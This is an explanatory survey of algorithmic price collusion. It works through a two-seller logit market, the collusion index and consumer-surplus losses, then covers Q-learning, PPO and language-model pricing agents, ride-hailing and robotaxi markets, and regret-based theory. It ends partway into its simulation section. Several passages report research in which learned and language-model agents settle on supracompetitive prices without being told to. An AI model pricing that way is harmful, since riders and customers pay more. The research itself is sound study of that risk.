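# Competition and collusion among pricing algorithms, and what collusion would cost riders in shared mobility

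## Competitive prices, collusive prices and the loss to consumers

Algorithmic pricing is the use of software to set a firm's prices. The simplest programs follow a rule written by a person, such as staying one cent below the cheapest rival. A *pricing agent* sets a seller's prices by itself, without such a rule, by learning from the results of earlier prices or by reasoning about the market. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, note that the share of AI jobs among pricing jobs has grown more than tenfold since 2010, and that airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have begun to use generative AI for pricing.

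When several sellers in the same market set prices by algorithm, their programs may undercut one another until prices are low. They may also settle on high prices, even though nobody has instructed them to and the firms have not communicated. Both outcomes are possible for taxi-like rides, where a handful of companies set fares by software. Telling the two outcomes apart requires a benchmark for what counts as a high price, which the economics of price competition provides.

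### Two sellers and their prices

In Bertrand competition, named after Joseph Bertrand, who described it in 1883, two sellers with the same cost per unit offer an identical good, and customers buy from whichever is cheaper. At any price above cost, a seller can win the whole market by charging a cent less, so the two undercut each other until the price equals cost. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, starts from this case.

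Few goods are that interchangeable. One shop is nearer or one brand tastes better, and some customers will pay a little extra for the one they like. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) explains that such differences give each seller some market power, so prices settle above cost even when the sellers compete as hard as they can. This *competitive price* is the price at which no seller gains by changing its own price alone. Game theorists call it the Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game (a game the sellers play only once).

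A single numerical market runs through most of the research on pricing agents. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used it for the best-known simulations in the field, and many later researchers kept it so that their numbers would be comparable. Two sellers each offer one product. Of all potential customers, the share that buys from seller $i$ is

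$$q_i=\frac{e^{(a-p_i)/\mu}}{e^{(a-p_1)/\mu}+e^{(a-p_2)/\mu}+e^{a_0/\mu}}$$

Here $p_i$ is the seller's price and $a=2$ is the quality of each product, measured in money. The *outside option*, whatever a customer does instead of buying from either seller, has the value $a_0=0$. Each unit costs $c=1$ to make. The parameter $\mu=0.25$ measures differentiation, or how much customers' tastes vary. At this value, a seller that charges 0.10 less than its rival sells about 49% more than the rival. As $\mu$ shrinks toward zero, the cheaper seller gets all the sales, as in the identical-goods case. Economists call this *logit* demand.

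The competitive price comes from weighing two effects. If a seller raises its price slightly, it earns more from every customer who stays, and it loses its margin $p-c$ on every customer who leaves. Under logit demand customers leave at the rate $q(1-q)/\mu$. The gain and the loss balance when

$$p-c=\frac{\mu}{1-q}$$

When both sellers charge the same price, the solution is 1.473. Each seller then serves 47.1% of potential customers, and about 6% buy nothing. These values satisfy the equation, since 0.25 divided by 0.529 is 0.473, the margin at that price. Profit per seller is 0.473 × 0.471, or 0.223.

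Now suppose that one owner holds both products. This owner does not mind when a customer of the first product switches to the second. Only customers who walk away from both are a loss, and when the two prices rise together each product loses customers at the lower rate $q(1-2q)/\mu$. The balance becomes

$$p-c=\frac{\mu}{1-2q}$$

and the solution is a price of 1.925, with sales of 36.5% per product and a profit of 0.337 on each. This is the *joint-profit price*, the price that maximizes the sellers' combined profit. Banerjee (2023), in *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, gives the same two prices to four decimals, and Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025), in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the same profits. The joint-profit price is finite only because of the outside option,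 as *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) points out. Customers with nowhere else to go would pay anything.

Two separate sellers would each prefer a price of 1.925 to 1.473 because they would earn about 50% more profit. But if one charges 1.925, the other does best by cutting its price to about 1.66, which raises its profit for that period from 0.337 to 0.412 and lowers the first seller's to 0.201. Sellers who compete only once will therefore end up charging 1.473. Any price above that level is a *supracompetitive price*, whatever its cause.

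### Cartels and tacit collusion

The oldest way to overcome the temptation is an explicit cartel, in which sellers talk, agree on a price and perhaps police one another. The FTC, one of the two US federal competition authorities, defines price fixing as an agreement among competitors, whether written, spoken or inferred from their conduct. Such an agreement can bring up to ten years in prison. A firm that sees a rival's price and decides on its own to match it breaks no law.

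Sellers can also keep prices high without an agreement. In *tacit collusion*, each seller keeps its price high because it expects the others to respond to a cut with low prices. This requires sellers to interact repeatedly and be somewhat patient. Economists measure patience by the *discount factor* $\delta$, the weight between 0 and 1 that a seller gives to the next period's profit relative to this period's.

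In the worked market the arithmetic is short. Suppose both sellers charge 1.925 and each expects that a single cut would send both back to 1.473 for good. Holding the price earns 0.3375 in every period. Cutting earns 0.4117 once and 0.2229 in every period after that. Holding is the better choice when

$$\frac{0.3375}{1-\delta}\;\ge\;0.4117+\frac{\delta\times 0.2229}{1-\delta}$$

which works out to a discount factor of at least 0.39. Calvano and colleagues put the threshold at about 40%, and they gave their own agents a discount factor of 0.95, so for those agents the joint-profit price was well within reach. With identical goods the threshold is one half, by the calculation of Ivaldi and colleagues, because an undercutting seller takes the entire market for a period and earns nothing afterwards.

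Ivaldi and colleagues set two conditions for a threat to punish price cuts to work. The punishment must cost the deviating seller more than the cut brought in, and the other sellers must find it in their own interest to carry it out. Returning to the competitive price easily meets the second condition, because each seller is then doing the best it can against the other. Harsher punishments, such as a period of prices below the competitive level, can sustain high prices among less patient sellers, but they also hurt the seller that inflicts them. Researchers have turned to simulations and experiments because the theory identifies which prices could last, but not which of them a given set of sellers will reach or whether they will reach a high one at all.

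Researchers define "collusion" differently, and some of their disputes are over the definition. Calvano and colleagues reserve the word for high prices sustained by a scheme of reward and punishment. In their view, a program that overcharges because it has failed to find a profitable price cut is making a mistake, and its owner would probably replace it. Fish and colleagues define algorithmic collusion more widely, as any supracompetitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without humans designing them to do so. Deng and colleagues likewise apply the word to any outcome above the competitive price. Customers pay the same either way, but the cause matters a good deal to a regulator because a mistake may correct itself, while a stable punishment scheme will not.

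### The collusion index

Researchers need to compare markets that differ in costs, demand and number of sellers, and raw prices are useless for that. The usual measure is the *collusion index*:

$$\Delta=\frac{\bar\pi-\pi^N}{\pi^M-\pi^N}$$

In this formula, $\bar\pi$ is the average profit per seller that the market produced, $\pi^N$ is the profit at the competitive price (0.223 in the worked market), and $\pi^M$ is the profit at the joint-profit price (0.337). An index of 0 means competition and 1 means full collusion.

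The index is a share of extra profit, not of the price increase. An index of 0.85, close to what Calvano and colleagues report for their Q-learning agents, means a profit of 0.320 per seller. Sellers earn this profit when both charge about 1.77, which is only 65% of the way from the competitive price to the joint-profit price. The two percentages differ because the profit curve is nearly flat close to its peak, so the last part of a price increase adds little profit.

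The index is more seriously misleading when prices exceed 1.925, the level that maximizes joint profit. Above that price, so many customers give up on both products that profit falls, and the index falls with it. At a price of 2.35, each seller earns 0.223, the same as under competition, and the index is back at zero. A low index is therefore evidence of competition only if prices are low too. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reports a second index, based on prices, alongside the profit index because some language models in its experiments priced above the joint-profit level.

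Simulations also add a small distortion. The agents of Calvano and colleagues choose from 15 prices, which do not include the competitive price of 1.473, so two agents that both charge the nearest price above it already score about 0.12.

### What consumers lose

*Consumer surplus* is what buyers would have been willing to pay minus what they do pay, added up over all buyers. A customer who would have paid 1.90 for something that costs 1.50 has a surplus of 0.40. For logit demand there is an exact formula, which with two sellers reads

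$$CS=\mu\,\ln\!\left(e^{(a-p_1)/\mu}+e^{(a-p_2)/\mu}+e^{a_0/\mu}\right)$$

The logarithmic formula gives the average value, net of price, that customers get when each picks whichever of the three options suits them best. If one seller raises its price by a cent, consumer surplus falls by a cent times the number of people who buy from that seller, which is how a measure of consumers' loss should behave.

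At the competitive price, the sum inside the brackets is 17.47, and consumer surplus is 0.25 × ln 17.47, or 0.715 per potential customer. At the joint-profit price, the sum is 3.70 and consumer surplus is 0.327. The 31% price increase therefore reduces consumer surplus by 54%. The table shows the market at four prices, with both sellers charging the same price.

| | Competitive price | Index of 0.85 | Joint-profit price | Far above it |
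|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.473 | 1.766 | 1.925 | 2.350 |
| Profit per seller | 0.223 | 0.320 | 0.337 | 0.223 |
| Collusion index | 0 | 0.85 | 1 | 0 |
| Customers who buy nothing | 6% | 16% | 27% | 67% |
| Consumer surplus | 0.715 | 0.452 | 0.327 | 0.100 |
| Consumers' loss | none | 37% | 54% | 86% |

Consumers thus lose about 37% of their surplus at an index of 0.85. Moving from there to full collusion would raise each seller's profit by only 0.017 but reduce consumer surplus by another 0.125. Consumer losses can therefore differ considerably between two markets with rather similar indices.

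Part of what consumers lose goes to the sellers. At the joint-profit price of 1.925, consumers lose 0.388 and the two sellers together gain 0.229. The remaining 0.159 is lost to both, because some customers who would pay more than the cost of 1, but not 1.925, no longer buy.

Percentage changes in logit surplus depend on where zero is set. The formula in the lecture slides *Discrete Choice Modeling* includes an unknown constant, which cancels out of the difference in surplus between two prices but not out of a percentage. Here the outside option has the value 0, so surplus would be exactly zero without the two sellers, and "54%" means 54% of what the market's existence is worth to its customers. The figure also depends on the parameters used here. Better alternatives outside the market, or more sellers in it, would change both the competitive price and how far collusion could raise prices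 above it.

### How a pricing agent arrives at a price

Researchers have studied three kinds of pricing agent, which work quite differently. None of them has the demand formula at the start.

A *Q-learning* agent keeps a table. In the version of Calvano and colleagues, each row stands for a situation, namely the pair of prices that the two sellers charged in the last period, and each column stands for a price that the agent could charge now. Fifteen possible prices make 225 situations and 3,375 cells. Every cell holds an estimate of the long-run profit from charging that price in that situation. After each period the agent corrects one cell:

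$$Q_{\text{new}}=(1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}+\alpha\left(\pi+\delta\,Q_{\text{next}}\right)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the old estimate moves, $\pi$ is the profit just earned, and $Q_{\text{next}}$ is the best estimate in the row for the new situation. Suppose a cell holds 5.00, the agent earns 0.30, and the best cell in the next row holds 5.20. With $\alpha=0.15$ and $\delta=0.95$, the new entry is 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 4.94), or about 5.04. Most of the time a trained agent looks up its row and charges the price with the highest entry. During training it also tries prices at random, but less and less often. In one of the main settings of Calvano and colleagues, an agent still picks at random about two thirds of the time after 100,000 periods. The method is slow because each period improves only one cell.

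A *policy-gradient* agent replaces the table of prices with a neural network, a large adjustable formula that takes recent prices as input and outputs probabilities for the prices it might charge next. The agent draws a price from these probabilities and observes the profit. If the profit is higher than its running estimate of what to expect, training adjusts the network to make that price more likely in similar circumstances. If the profit is lower, training makes the price less likely. A popular variant, PPO (proximal policy optimization), caps how far any one update can shift the probabilities, which keeps the learning stable. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) explains that a Q-learning table treats 1.50 and 1.51 as unrelated labels, whereas a network can work with any price on a continuous scale and apply what it learns about one price to nearby prices. Deng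 and colleagues nevertheless restricted their PPO agents to the same 15 prices as their Q-learning agents, to keep the comparison fair.

A *language-model agent* is a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, that receives written instructions each period and answers with a price. In Fish and colleagues' design, the instructions contain the goal of maximizing the user's long-run profit, the cost per unit, a hint not to price above a certain ceiling, and a table of everyone's prices and the firm's own sales and profits for the last 100 periods. Because the model has no memory between calls, it writes down its plans and insights each period, and the software adds these notes to the next period's instructions. Lee used a shorter version with 20 periods of history and notes of at most 40 words each.

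Q-learning and policy-gradient agents start with no information about how markets work and must set many bad prices before they set good ones. A language model has already been trained on a vast amount of human writing, some of it about price wars and undercutting, and can set a sensible price within a few periods. Its behaviour also depends on how its instructions are worded, whereas Q-learning uses a table of numbers and takes no written instructions.

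### Rides as a product

*Shared mobility* here means on-demand rides that customers buy through a platform. It covers ride-hailing services with human drivers, such as Uber and Lyft, and driverless robotaxi services, such as Waymo. As in the worked market, a few companies sell similar rides, and riders who find them all too expensive take the bus. But rides differ from ordinary goods in ways that affect every concept above.

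A ride-hailing platform sets both the rider's fare and the driver's pay. In the model of *Idle wage as a tool to regulate the relationship between ride-hailing platforms* (2024), the platform also matches riders with drivers, riders decide whether to request a trip, and drivers decide whether to work. Because platforms set both prices, two of them could collude to hold down drivers' pay as well as to keep fares high. The FTC's definition of price fixing covers agreements among competing employers about wages as well as agreements about prices.

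Riders also care about waiting, and the wait depends on how many idle cars are nearby. Suppose a rider would pay 0.30 to avoid each minute of waiting, and faces a fare of 10 and a five-minute wait. If two equal platforms pooled their idle cars, the density of cars would double, and the distance to the nearest one would fall by about 29% if the cars were scattered at random. The wait would drop to roughly three and a half minutes, and the fare could rise by 0.44 before the rider was worse off. Competing platforms give up this advantage. In the two-platform model of *Regulating TNCs* (2019) (a TNC is a "transportation network company", the American legal term for firms like Uber), each platform's waiting time depends only on its own idle cars. *Competitive ride-sourcing market with a third-party integrator* (2020) cites earlier work on two competing platforms which concluded, for this reason,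 that competition does not necessarily lower fares or raise welfare.

That argument supports shared dispatch but does little to justify collusion. Platforms that collude tacitly still send out only their own cars, so riders pay the higher fare without the benefit of a pooled fleet. Their waits shorten only to the extent that high fares drive other riders away and leave more cars idle.

Collusion is harder to measure in ride markets because the "joint-profit fare" can mean two different numbers. One is the fare set by a single owner of both platforms, who would pool the cars, and the other is the fare set by two colluding platforms, which would not. The competitive fare is also uncertain, because it is still an open question whether the model in *Regulating TNCs* has an equilibrium, and whether it has only one. Any error in the competitive fare would carry over to a collusion index that uses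 it as a benchmark.

Riders and drivers can also *multi-home*, meaning they use several platforms at once. A rider with two apps open can compare fares in seconds, which pushes the market toward the identical-goods case. *Decreasing Wages in Gig Economy* (2024) summarizes a model by Bryan and Gans in which riders and drivers both multi-home and neither platform makes any profit. The same paper derives conditions under which two undifferentiated platforms can both survive, and interprets this as a sign of tacit collusion. In a model by Bernstein and co-authors, one driver can earn more by working for both platforms, but no driver is better off once all of them do it.

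Robotaxi operators have no drivers to pay or to lose to a rival. They own or control their cars, and the size of each fleet is roughly fixed from day to day. An operator whose cars are all busy gains nothing from undercutting a rival and cannot punish a rival's price cut, so the number of idle cars affects both the temptation to cut fares and the ability to retaliate. Operators also decide where idle cars wait, so two fleets could avoid competing without changing their fares, for instance if each kept its cars out of the districts that the other serves best.

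## What theory predicts when prices are set by algorithms

The arithmetic that put the required discount factor at 0.39 in the two-seller market works in any market where the same sellers meet again and again. Write $\pi^C$ for a seller's profit per period at the collusive price, $\pi^D$ for its profit in the period in which it undercuts, and $\pi^N$ for its profit at the competitive price. If a single cut ends the high prices for good, solving the earlier inequality for the discount factor shows that holding the price pays when

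$$\delta\;\ge\;\frac{\pi^D-\pi^C}{\pi^D-\pi^N}$$

The numerator of the fraction is the one-off gain from cutting the price, and the denominator is how far profit falls once the price war begins. In the two-seller market these are 0.074 and 0.189, so the fraction is 0.39.

Modest collusion takes less patience. A common price of 1.77 brings 85% of the extra profit and needs a discount factor of only 0.23. Sellers need more patience when rivals are slow to detect price cuts or when there are more sellers. If a rival takes ten periods to notice a cut, the required discount factor rises from 0.39 to 0.91. With identical goods and $n$ sellers, the threshold is $1-1/n$, which is 0.8 for five sellers.

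These thresholds are easily met when software reprices often. At an interest rate of 10% a year, the discount factor from one day to the next is about 0.9997. If rivals can see each other's prices, impatience alone will rarely stop them from colluding.

The threat can look like ordinary competition. One such threat is the *grim trigger*, a permanent price war after a single price cut. Dorner (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion*, distinguishes punishments that cost the punisher money from those that do not, and notes that sellers in fully competitive markets also answer price cuts with price cuts. A matched cut is therefore weak evidence of collusion. The evidence is much stronger when a seller cuts its price below its most profitable response.

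### Demand forecasts and the temptation to cut

Pricing software also forecasts demand, and a forecast changes how much a firm can gain by undercutting its rivals. Miklós-Thal and Tucker argued in *Collusion by Algorithm* (2019) that this can benefit customers.

In a simple example, two sellers offer identical goods that cost nothing to make, and customers will pay up to 1. Each period brings either 100 or 300 customers, with equal odds. Without forecasts, each seller expects to earn 100 in a period if both charge 1, and nearly 200 by undercutting slightly, so the threshold is one half. With perfect forecasts, a seller can wait for a busy period, when undercutting earns nearly 300 instead of 150. The seller then gains nearly 150 but loses an average of 100 in each later period, so the threshold rises to 0.6.

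Sellers with a discount factor of 0.55 could charge 1 all the time if they could not forecast demand. Once they can forecast it, they must lower the busy-period price to about 0.52 to deter undercutting. The average customer then pays 0.64.

Forecasts also let colluding sellers fit their price to demand, which raises their profit. Miklós-Thal and Tucker model both effects and find that better forecasts can lower prices and raise consumer surplus. This result depends on sellers' patience being close to the threshold and on busy spells ending before rivals respond. Sellers that reprice every few minutes meet neither condition well, since a rival can respond to a price cut while demand is still high. The argument is stronger where rivals are slow to notice price cuts.

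### The folk theorem

A discount factor above the threshold means only that high prices could last. The general result is the *folk theorem*, and Fudenberg and Maskin proved a well-known version of it in 1986. Roughly, if sellers are patient enough and can observe one another, any feasible division of profits can arise in an equilibrium of the repeated game, provided each seller gets more than the lowest profit its rivals could force on it.

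With a discount factor of 0.95, the two sellers in the worked market could charge 1.473, 1.77 or 1.925 forever. They could even get stuck at 2.20, where both would gain by lowering their prices together, because sustaining that price requires a discount factor of only 0.77. The theory therefore doesn't predict which of these prices they will charge.

Members of a cartel pick a price by talking, but the folk theorem does not explain how pricing agents that do not communicate would arrive at one. In *A Critique of Reinforcement-Learning Approaches to Collusion in Oligopoly*, Pai, Ramaswamy and Victoria (2025) argue that a collusive strategy may be stable once both sellers use it, but that the conditions under which a given learning algorithm would discover it remain unclear.

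### Regret, and what it guarantees

Learning theory starts from the other end, with a rule for adjusting prices, and works out where the rule leads. Its central measure is *regret*: the extra profit that a seller would have earned, looking back, by charging the best single price throughout. If $p_t$ is the seller's price in period $t$ and $r_t$ is the rival's, regret after $T$ periods is

$$R_T=\max_p\sum_{t=1}^{T}\pi(p,r_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\pi(p_t,r_t)$$

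A learner is *no-regret* if its average regret, $R_T/T$, shrinks to zero whatever the rival does. One example is *multiplicative weights*, which gives every price a weight, raises the weights of prices that would have done well in the last period, and picks prices at random in proportion to their weights.

Suppose two sellers have each charged 1.925 for 100 periods and earned 33.7. Either one would have earned 41.2 by charging 1.66 against the same rival prices, so each has a regret of about 7.4, which is growing steadily. A no-regret learner cannot keep charging 1.925 under these conditions. But the calculation holds the rival's past prices fixed, so it ignores the price war that a cut might have started. A seller that gives up a quick gain to keep both prices profitably high will therefore have high regret, even though it has made no mistake.

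No-regret learners need not compete prices down. Suppose two sellers with no costs offer identical goods to customers who will pay up to 1. Suppose also that the sellers always charge the same price, which varies so that it is at or above $p$ in a fraction $1/(ep)$ of periods, for every $p$ between $1/e$ (about 0.37) and 1. The price then averages 0.74, and each seller earns half of that, 0.37. A seller that had stuck to one price $p$ would have won the whole market whenever the shared price was higher, and earned $p\times 1/(ep)$, which is again 0.37. Neither seller therefore has any regret, although the competitive price is zero.

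Patterns of this kind are called *coarse correlated equilibria*, and Bichler and colleagues explain that the no-regret property guarantees nothing more. In *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners*, Maiti, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that patterns with high prices exist for every demand curve that does not slope upwards, and that some pair of no-regret learners will reach such a pattern. They add that an off-the-shelf no-regret algorithm may never come close to one.

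A stricter measure closes the gap. *Swap regret* is computed separately for each price that the seller has used. In the example, a seller looks only at the periods in which both charged 1 and finds that 0.99 would have nearly doubled its profit. Two learners without swap regret cannot keep up the pattern, and Maiti and colleagues show that each ends up earning no more than the profit available one price step above cost. Some economists have proposed auditing sellers' swap regret for this reason. The outcome depends on who else is in the market:

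| Sellers of identical goods | Can high prices last? |
|---|---|
| Two no-regret learners | Yes |
| Two learners without swap regret | No |
| One of each | Yes, for at least some demand curves |
| Three or more, at least two without swap regret | No |

Even among ordinary no-regret learners, the highest sustainable profits shrink exponentially as sellers are added. In computations by Maiti and colleagues, these profits become negligible with more than five firms.

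### Learners that reach the competitive price

Multiplicative weights and many other standard methods also almost never charge a price whose average past performance is clearly worse than another's. Theorists call such learners *mean-based*. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that two mean-based no-regret learners selling identical goods end up at competitive prices. The proof does not guarantee that this happens quickly, because its bound on the waiting time contains the factor $k^{3k}$, where $k$ is the number of possible prices. For 20 prices, that factor is about $10^{78}$.

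*Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* extends the result to logit demand and to a much wider class of learners. It requires only that a learner nearly always avoids a price if another price would have earned more in almost every past period. Learners without swap regret and mean-based learners both meet this condition.

Suppose neither seller in the worked market charges more than 1.925. The best reply to 1.925 is 1.66, and the best reply to any lower price is below 1.66. Any price above 1.66 therefore earns less than 1.66 would, whatever the rival charges up to 1.925, and both learners drop it. With 1.66 as the new ceiling, the same reasoning removes prices above 1.55, then 1.51, then 1.49, moving toward the competitive price of 1.473. It also removes prices that are too low. When sellers choose from a finite list of prices, both end up within two steps of the competitive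 price on that list in almost every period.

This result depends on the assumption that the learners are short-sighted, meaning that they ignore future profit. Memory alone does not change the result, even though an agent that remembers the last prices can punish a cut. A learner that runs a separate copy of its method for each recent pair of prices still ends up at the competitive price. Q-learning agents fall outside the theorem because they count future profit. They can learn that a price cut today leads to lower profit later, and avoid the cut even though it would raise profit immediately.

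Competition is not guaranteed when agents are far-sighted, but they may compete anyway. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports that PPO, which also aims at cumulative profit, moved toward the competitive price with both identical and differentiated goods. Existing theory explains little about such cases. Bichler and colleagues note that several learning methods provably reach the competitive equilibrium in special classes of games, but that little is known about which models of price competition belong to those classes.

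Few real sellers disclose their algorithms, so it is hard to check whether they meet the assumptions. A firm that buys a simple tool for testing prices may well have a short-sighted learner, but the theorems assume a market with two sellers who both have one.

### High prices without threats

In the main result of Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, only one seller installs a no-regret learner and leaves it running. A second seller then enters and optimizes against it. The goods are identical and cost nothing to make, and there is a fixed number of customers, who will each pay up to 1.

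If the second seller ignores the learner and draws a price uniformly at random between 0 and 1 in every period, the learner faces the same odds each time. A price of $p$ wins the market with probability $1-p$ and earns $p(1-p)$ on average, so the learner settles at 0.5 and earns 0.25. The random seller wins whenever its draw falls below 0.5, and earns 0.125 on average. Customers pay 0.375 on average, whereas competition would have brought the price close to zero.

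The second seller can do better by choosing its lottery carefully. The best lottery makes all prices from about 0.36 to 0.98 almost equally profitable for the learner, but those near the top slightly more so, and the learner therefore stays near the top. The second seller undercuts it in a little over 60% of periods and charges more in the rest, when the learner makes the sale. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues computed that each seller earns about 0.37 and that the average price is about 0.74. They also prove that any strategy that earns the second seller at least as much as random pricing leads to high prices, and that the learner shares in the profit.

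This matters for the definition of collusion because Calvano and colleagues hold that high prices come either from threats or from a failure to optimize, and here both can be absent. The second seller's prices do not respond to anything, so they cannot contain a threat. If the learner has no swap regret, neither seller could gain noticeably by switching to any other algorithm, so neither is failing to optimize.

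Arguably, the second seller still faces a deterrent. If it always charged low prices, the learner would adapt by lowering its own, which is part of why the second seller does best with a lottery that includes high prices. But nobody programmed the learner's response as a punishment, so a rule against programmed threats would not catch it.

The result assumes a market of two sellers, one of which commits to a learner that does not plan ahead. Commitment is realistic, since firms do leave pricing software in place for long periods. The restriction to two sellers is more serious. The theorem of Maiti and colleagues for three or more sellers implies that a second learner without swap regret would be enough to bring prices down. The proofs also assume that total demand is fixed, so no customer decides not to buy because prices are high. The version with logit demand also requires customers to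 be quite sensitive to price differences.

### Faster pricing and fixed rules

All the learners so far set their prices at the same moment, but many real sellers do not. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) collected frequent price data from large online retailers and built a model of sellers that differ in how quickly they can change prices. For allergy drugs, they found that two of the five largest retailers could change a price within the hour, one changed prices daily, and two did so weekly, early on Sunday morning.

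When one seller can change its price faster than its rival, prices rise even if neither seller learns anything or cares about the future. *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) gives a numerical example in which two sellers without costs face the demand $1-0.75p_i+0.5p_j$, where $p_i$ is a seller's own price and $p_j$ is its rival's. The competitive price is 1.00 and the joint-profit price is 2.00. If one seller responds instantly with its best reply, it charges $(2+p)/3$ when the slow seller charges $p$. The slow seller can no longer win many customers by cutting its price, because the fast seller's price will drop too. Its most profitable choice is to raise its price to 1.14, and the fast seller responds with 1.05. Both earn more than the 0.75 each would earn at the competitive price, and the fast seller gains more, earning 0.82.

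Commitment to a rule makes the effect far larger. Suppose the fast seller permanently commits to charging 1.93 if the rival charges exactly 2.15, and to making its most profitable reply to any other price. The slow seller earns 0.76 if it charges 2.15. The most it can earn at any other price is also 0.76, by charging 1.14, so it gains nothing by refusing. The fast seller earns 1.21, more than the 1.00 it would get as half of a perfect cartel. Brown and MacKay call this outcome *coercion*. Consumer surplus in the example is slightly lower than under full collusion and less than half of what it would be under competition.

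The slow seller in this model cares only about current profit, so it could never take part in ordinary tacit collusion. The fast seller can still coerce it, but must respond quickly and be unable, or at least unlikely, to change its own rule. Both conditions have some support. Vendors of repricing software advertise reaction times of about 90 seconds, and firms rewrite their rules much less often than the rules change prices. In the example, the fast seller earns more from coercion than from an equal share of a cartel's profit once its response is in force for more than about half of the slow seller's pricing period.

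The slow seller must also understand the rule. A rival would not discover a demand for exactly 2.15 by chance. Brown and MacKay therefore study a naive rival that sees only its own prices and profits and adjusts its price step by step toward higher profit. When the fast seller follows a simple rule that moves its price in proportion to the rival's, this rival also ends up charging more than the competitive price. Each time it tries a lower price, the fast seller's price drops too, so customers seem less responsive to price than they are.

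The size of the effect in practice is less certain. The retailer that updated prices daily charged about 10% more for the same allergy drugs than the fastest retailer, and those that updated weekly charged about 30% more. The model of unequal speed predicts this pattern, but differences in customers could also produce it. When Brown and MacKay fitted the model to the data, they estimated that prices were 5% higher and consumer surplus 4% lower than under simultaneous pricing. These losses are modest and far smaller than those in the coercive extreme.

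### Algorithms that rivals can read

Salcedo's *Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion* (2015) makes the boldest claim in this literature, that algorithms make collusion inevitable under some conditions. In the model, firms commit to an algorithm for a while, can occasionally replace it, and can sometimes decode a rival's algorithm.

If a firm's rival can decode its pricing algorithm, the algorithm can serve as an offer to raise prices together. When two firms are stuck at low prices, one of them can install a program that charges a low price for now but will match any increase. Once the other firm decodes the program, it sees that it would not lose its customers by charging more, so its best response is to raise its price. Either firm could make such an offer, so low prices cannot last in equilibrium. Salcedo concludes that for a certain range of parameters, joint profits are close to a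 monopolist's in *every* equilibrium, whereas the folk theorem allows both high and low prices.

Salcedo's result depends on firms being able to decode each other's pricing algorithms. A rival may be able to work out a rule such as "match the lowest price" from a few weeks of data. It would have much more trouble with a neural network that keeps changing, and firms treat their pricing code as a trade secret. Dorner observes that writers on algorithmic collusion often assume one algorithm can understand another, although this is a hard problem, particularly when each program's behaviour depends on its model of the other. The result is therefore best read as a warning about rules that are simple, stable and visible.

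### Sellers that ignore their rivals

A last route to high prices requires sellers to ignore their competitors. Many pricing tools do this by estimating demand only from a firm's own prices and sales. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, call such sellers *oblivious* and ask whether ignoring competitors is profitable.

Pricing algorithms can reach collusive prices through a statistical error. Suppose two sellers have no costs, and each faces demand of $2.5-p_i+0.4p_j$ plus random noise. The competitive price is 1.56 and the joint-profit price is 2.08. If the two prices rise and fall together, a seller that raises its price by 1 sees its sales drop by only 0.6, because its rival's matching increase adds back 0.4. The seller concludes that customers are less sensitive to its price than they are. The price that maximizes profit under this mistaken belief is 2.08,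 the joint-profit price. If the two prices move independently, the error disappears and the seller ends up at 1.56.

The outcome depends on whether the sellers' price experiments are correlated. In Wu and Zeevi's model, sellers re-estimate demand every period, charge the price that looks best, and add a small random change to keep learning. When these changes shrink toward zero over time, prices can settle at any of a continuum of levels. In simulations, most runs ended above the competitive price when both sellers experimented on the same schedule, but final prices clustered around that price when one seller experimented much more than the other.

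Wu and Zeevi then argue that the high prices would not last. The seller that experiments more estimates its demand accurately and can respond well, while the other keeps losing money to its errors. Each therefore has a reason to experiment more than its rival. If both keep experimenting indefinitely, prices converge to the competitive level, but the sellers keep losing some profit to random price changes. An *informed* seller, which includes the rival's price in its estimates, learns true demand without that loss. Being informed is the better choice whatever the rival does, and a market of informed sellers is competitive.

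The proofs assume linear demand that stays the same over time, sellers that maximize only the next period's revenue, and experiments that are independent across sellers. The condition in the proof for oblivious sellers is stricter than necessary, since simulated markets that violated it by a factor of 10 to 100 still converged. The assumption that sellers look only one period ahead matters more, because it rules out tacit collusion. If two informed sellers planned ahead, the folk theorem would apply again, and they would have better data for detecting price cuts.

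Sellers may also have little incentive to learn their rivals' prices. In the example above, random price changes of about 0.1 cost a seller around 0.4% of its revenue, and collecting rivals' prices could easily cost more. The assumption most likely to fail in real markets is that sellers experiment with prices independently. Two sellers that rent the same software may test higher prices in the same week, and customers would then seem to each seller to have no cheaper option.

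## Simulated markets with Q-learning sellers, and the comparison with people

The theorems about short-sighted learners do not cover Q-learning agents. When two Q-learning agents compete, the best price for each keeps shifting as the other learns, and there is no general theorem about how they end up behaving. Economists have therefore run such agents in simulated markets for hundreds of thousands of periods and examined the strategies they learned.

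In *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model*, Waltman and Kaymak (2008) simulated firms that chose how much to produce instead of what to charge. In a Cournot market, the price falls as total output rises, so firms collude by producing less. The simulated firms generally did so, although they usually stopped short of full collusion.

The agents restricted output even when they could not punish a rival for producing more. Calvano and colleagues point out that the reduction was larger still when the agents had no memory and ignored the future. An agent without memory cannot respond to what its rival did, and one that ignores the future has no reason to pass up a quick gain, so these agents may simply have failed to learn their best choice.

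A simulation shows collusion in the stricter sense only if its agents respond to a price cut in a way that makes the cut unprofitable. Calvano and colleagues were the first to document this clearly. Research on algorithmic collusion grew out of their results and those of a parallel study in which sellers take turns setting prices. Critics have since argued that the high prices come from faulty learning rather than collusion.

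### Two agents in the worked market

Calvano and colleagues placed two Q-learning agents in the market with a competitive price of 1.473 and a joint-profit price of 1.925. The agents set their prices at the same time, each choosing from 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97, evenly spaced about 0.04 apart.

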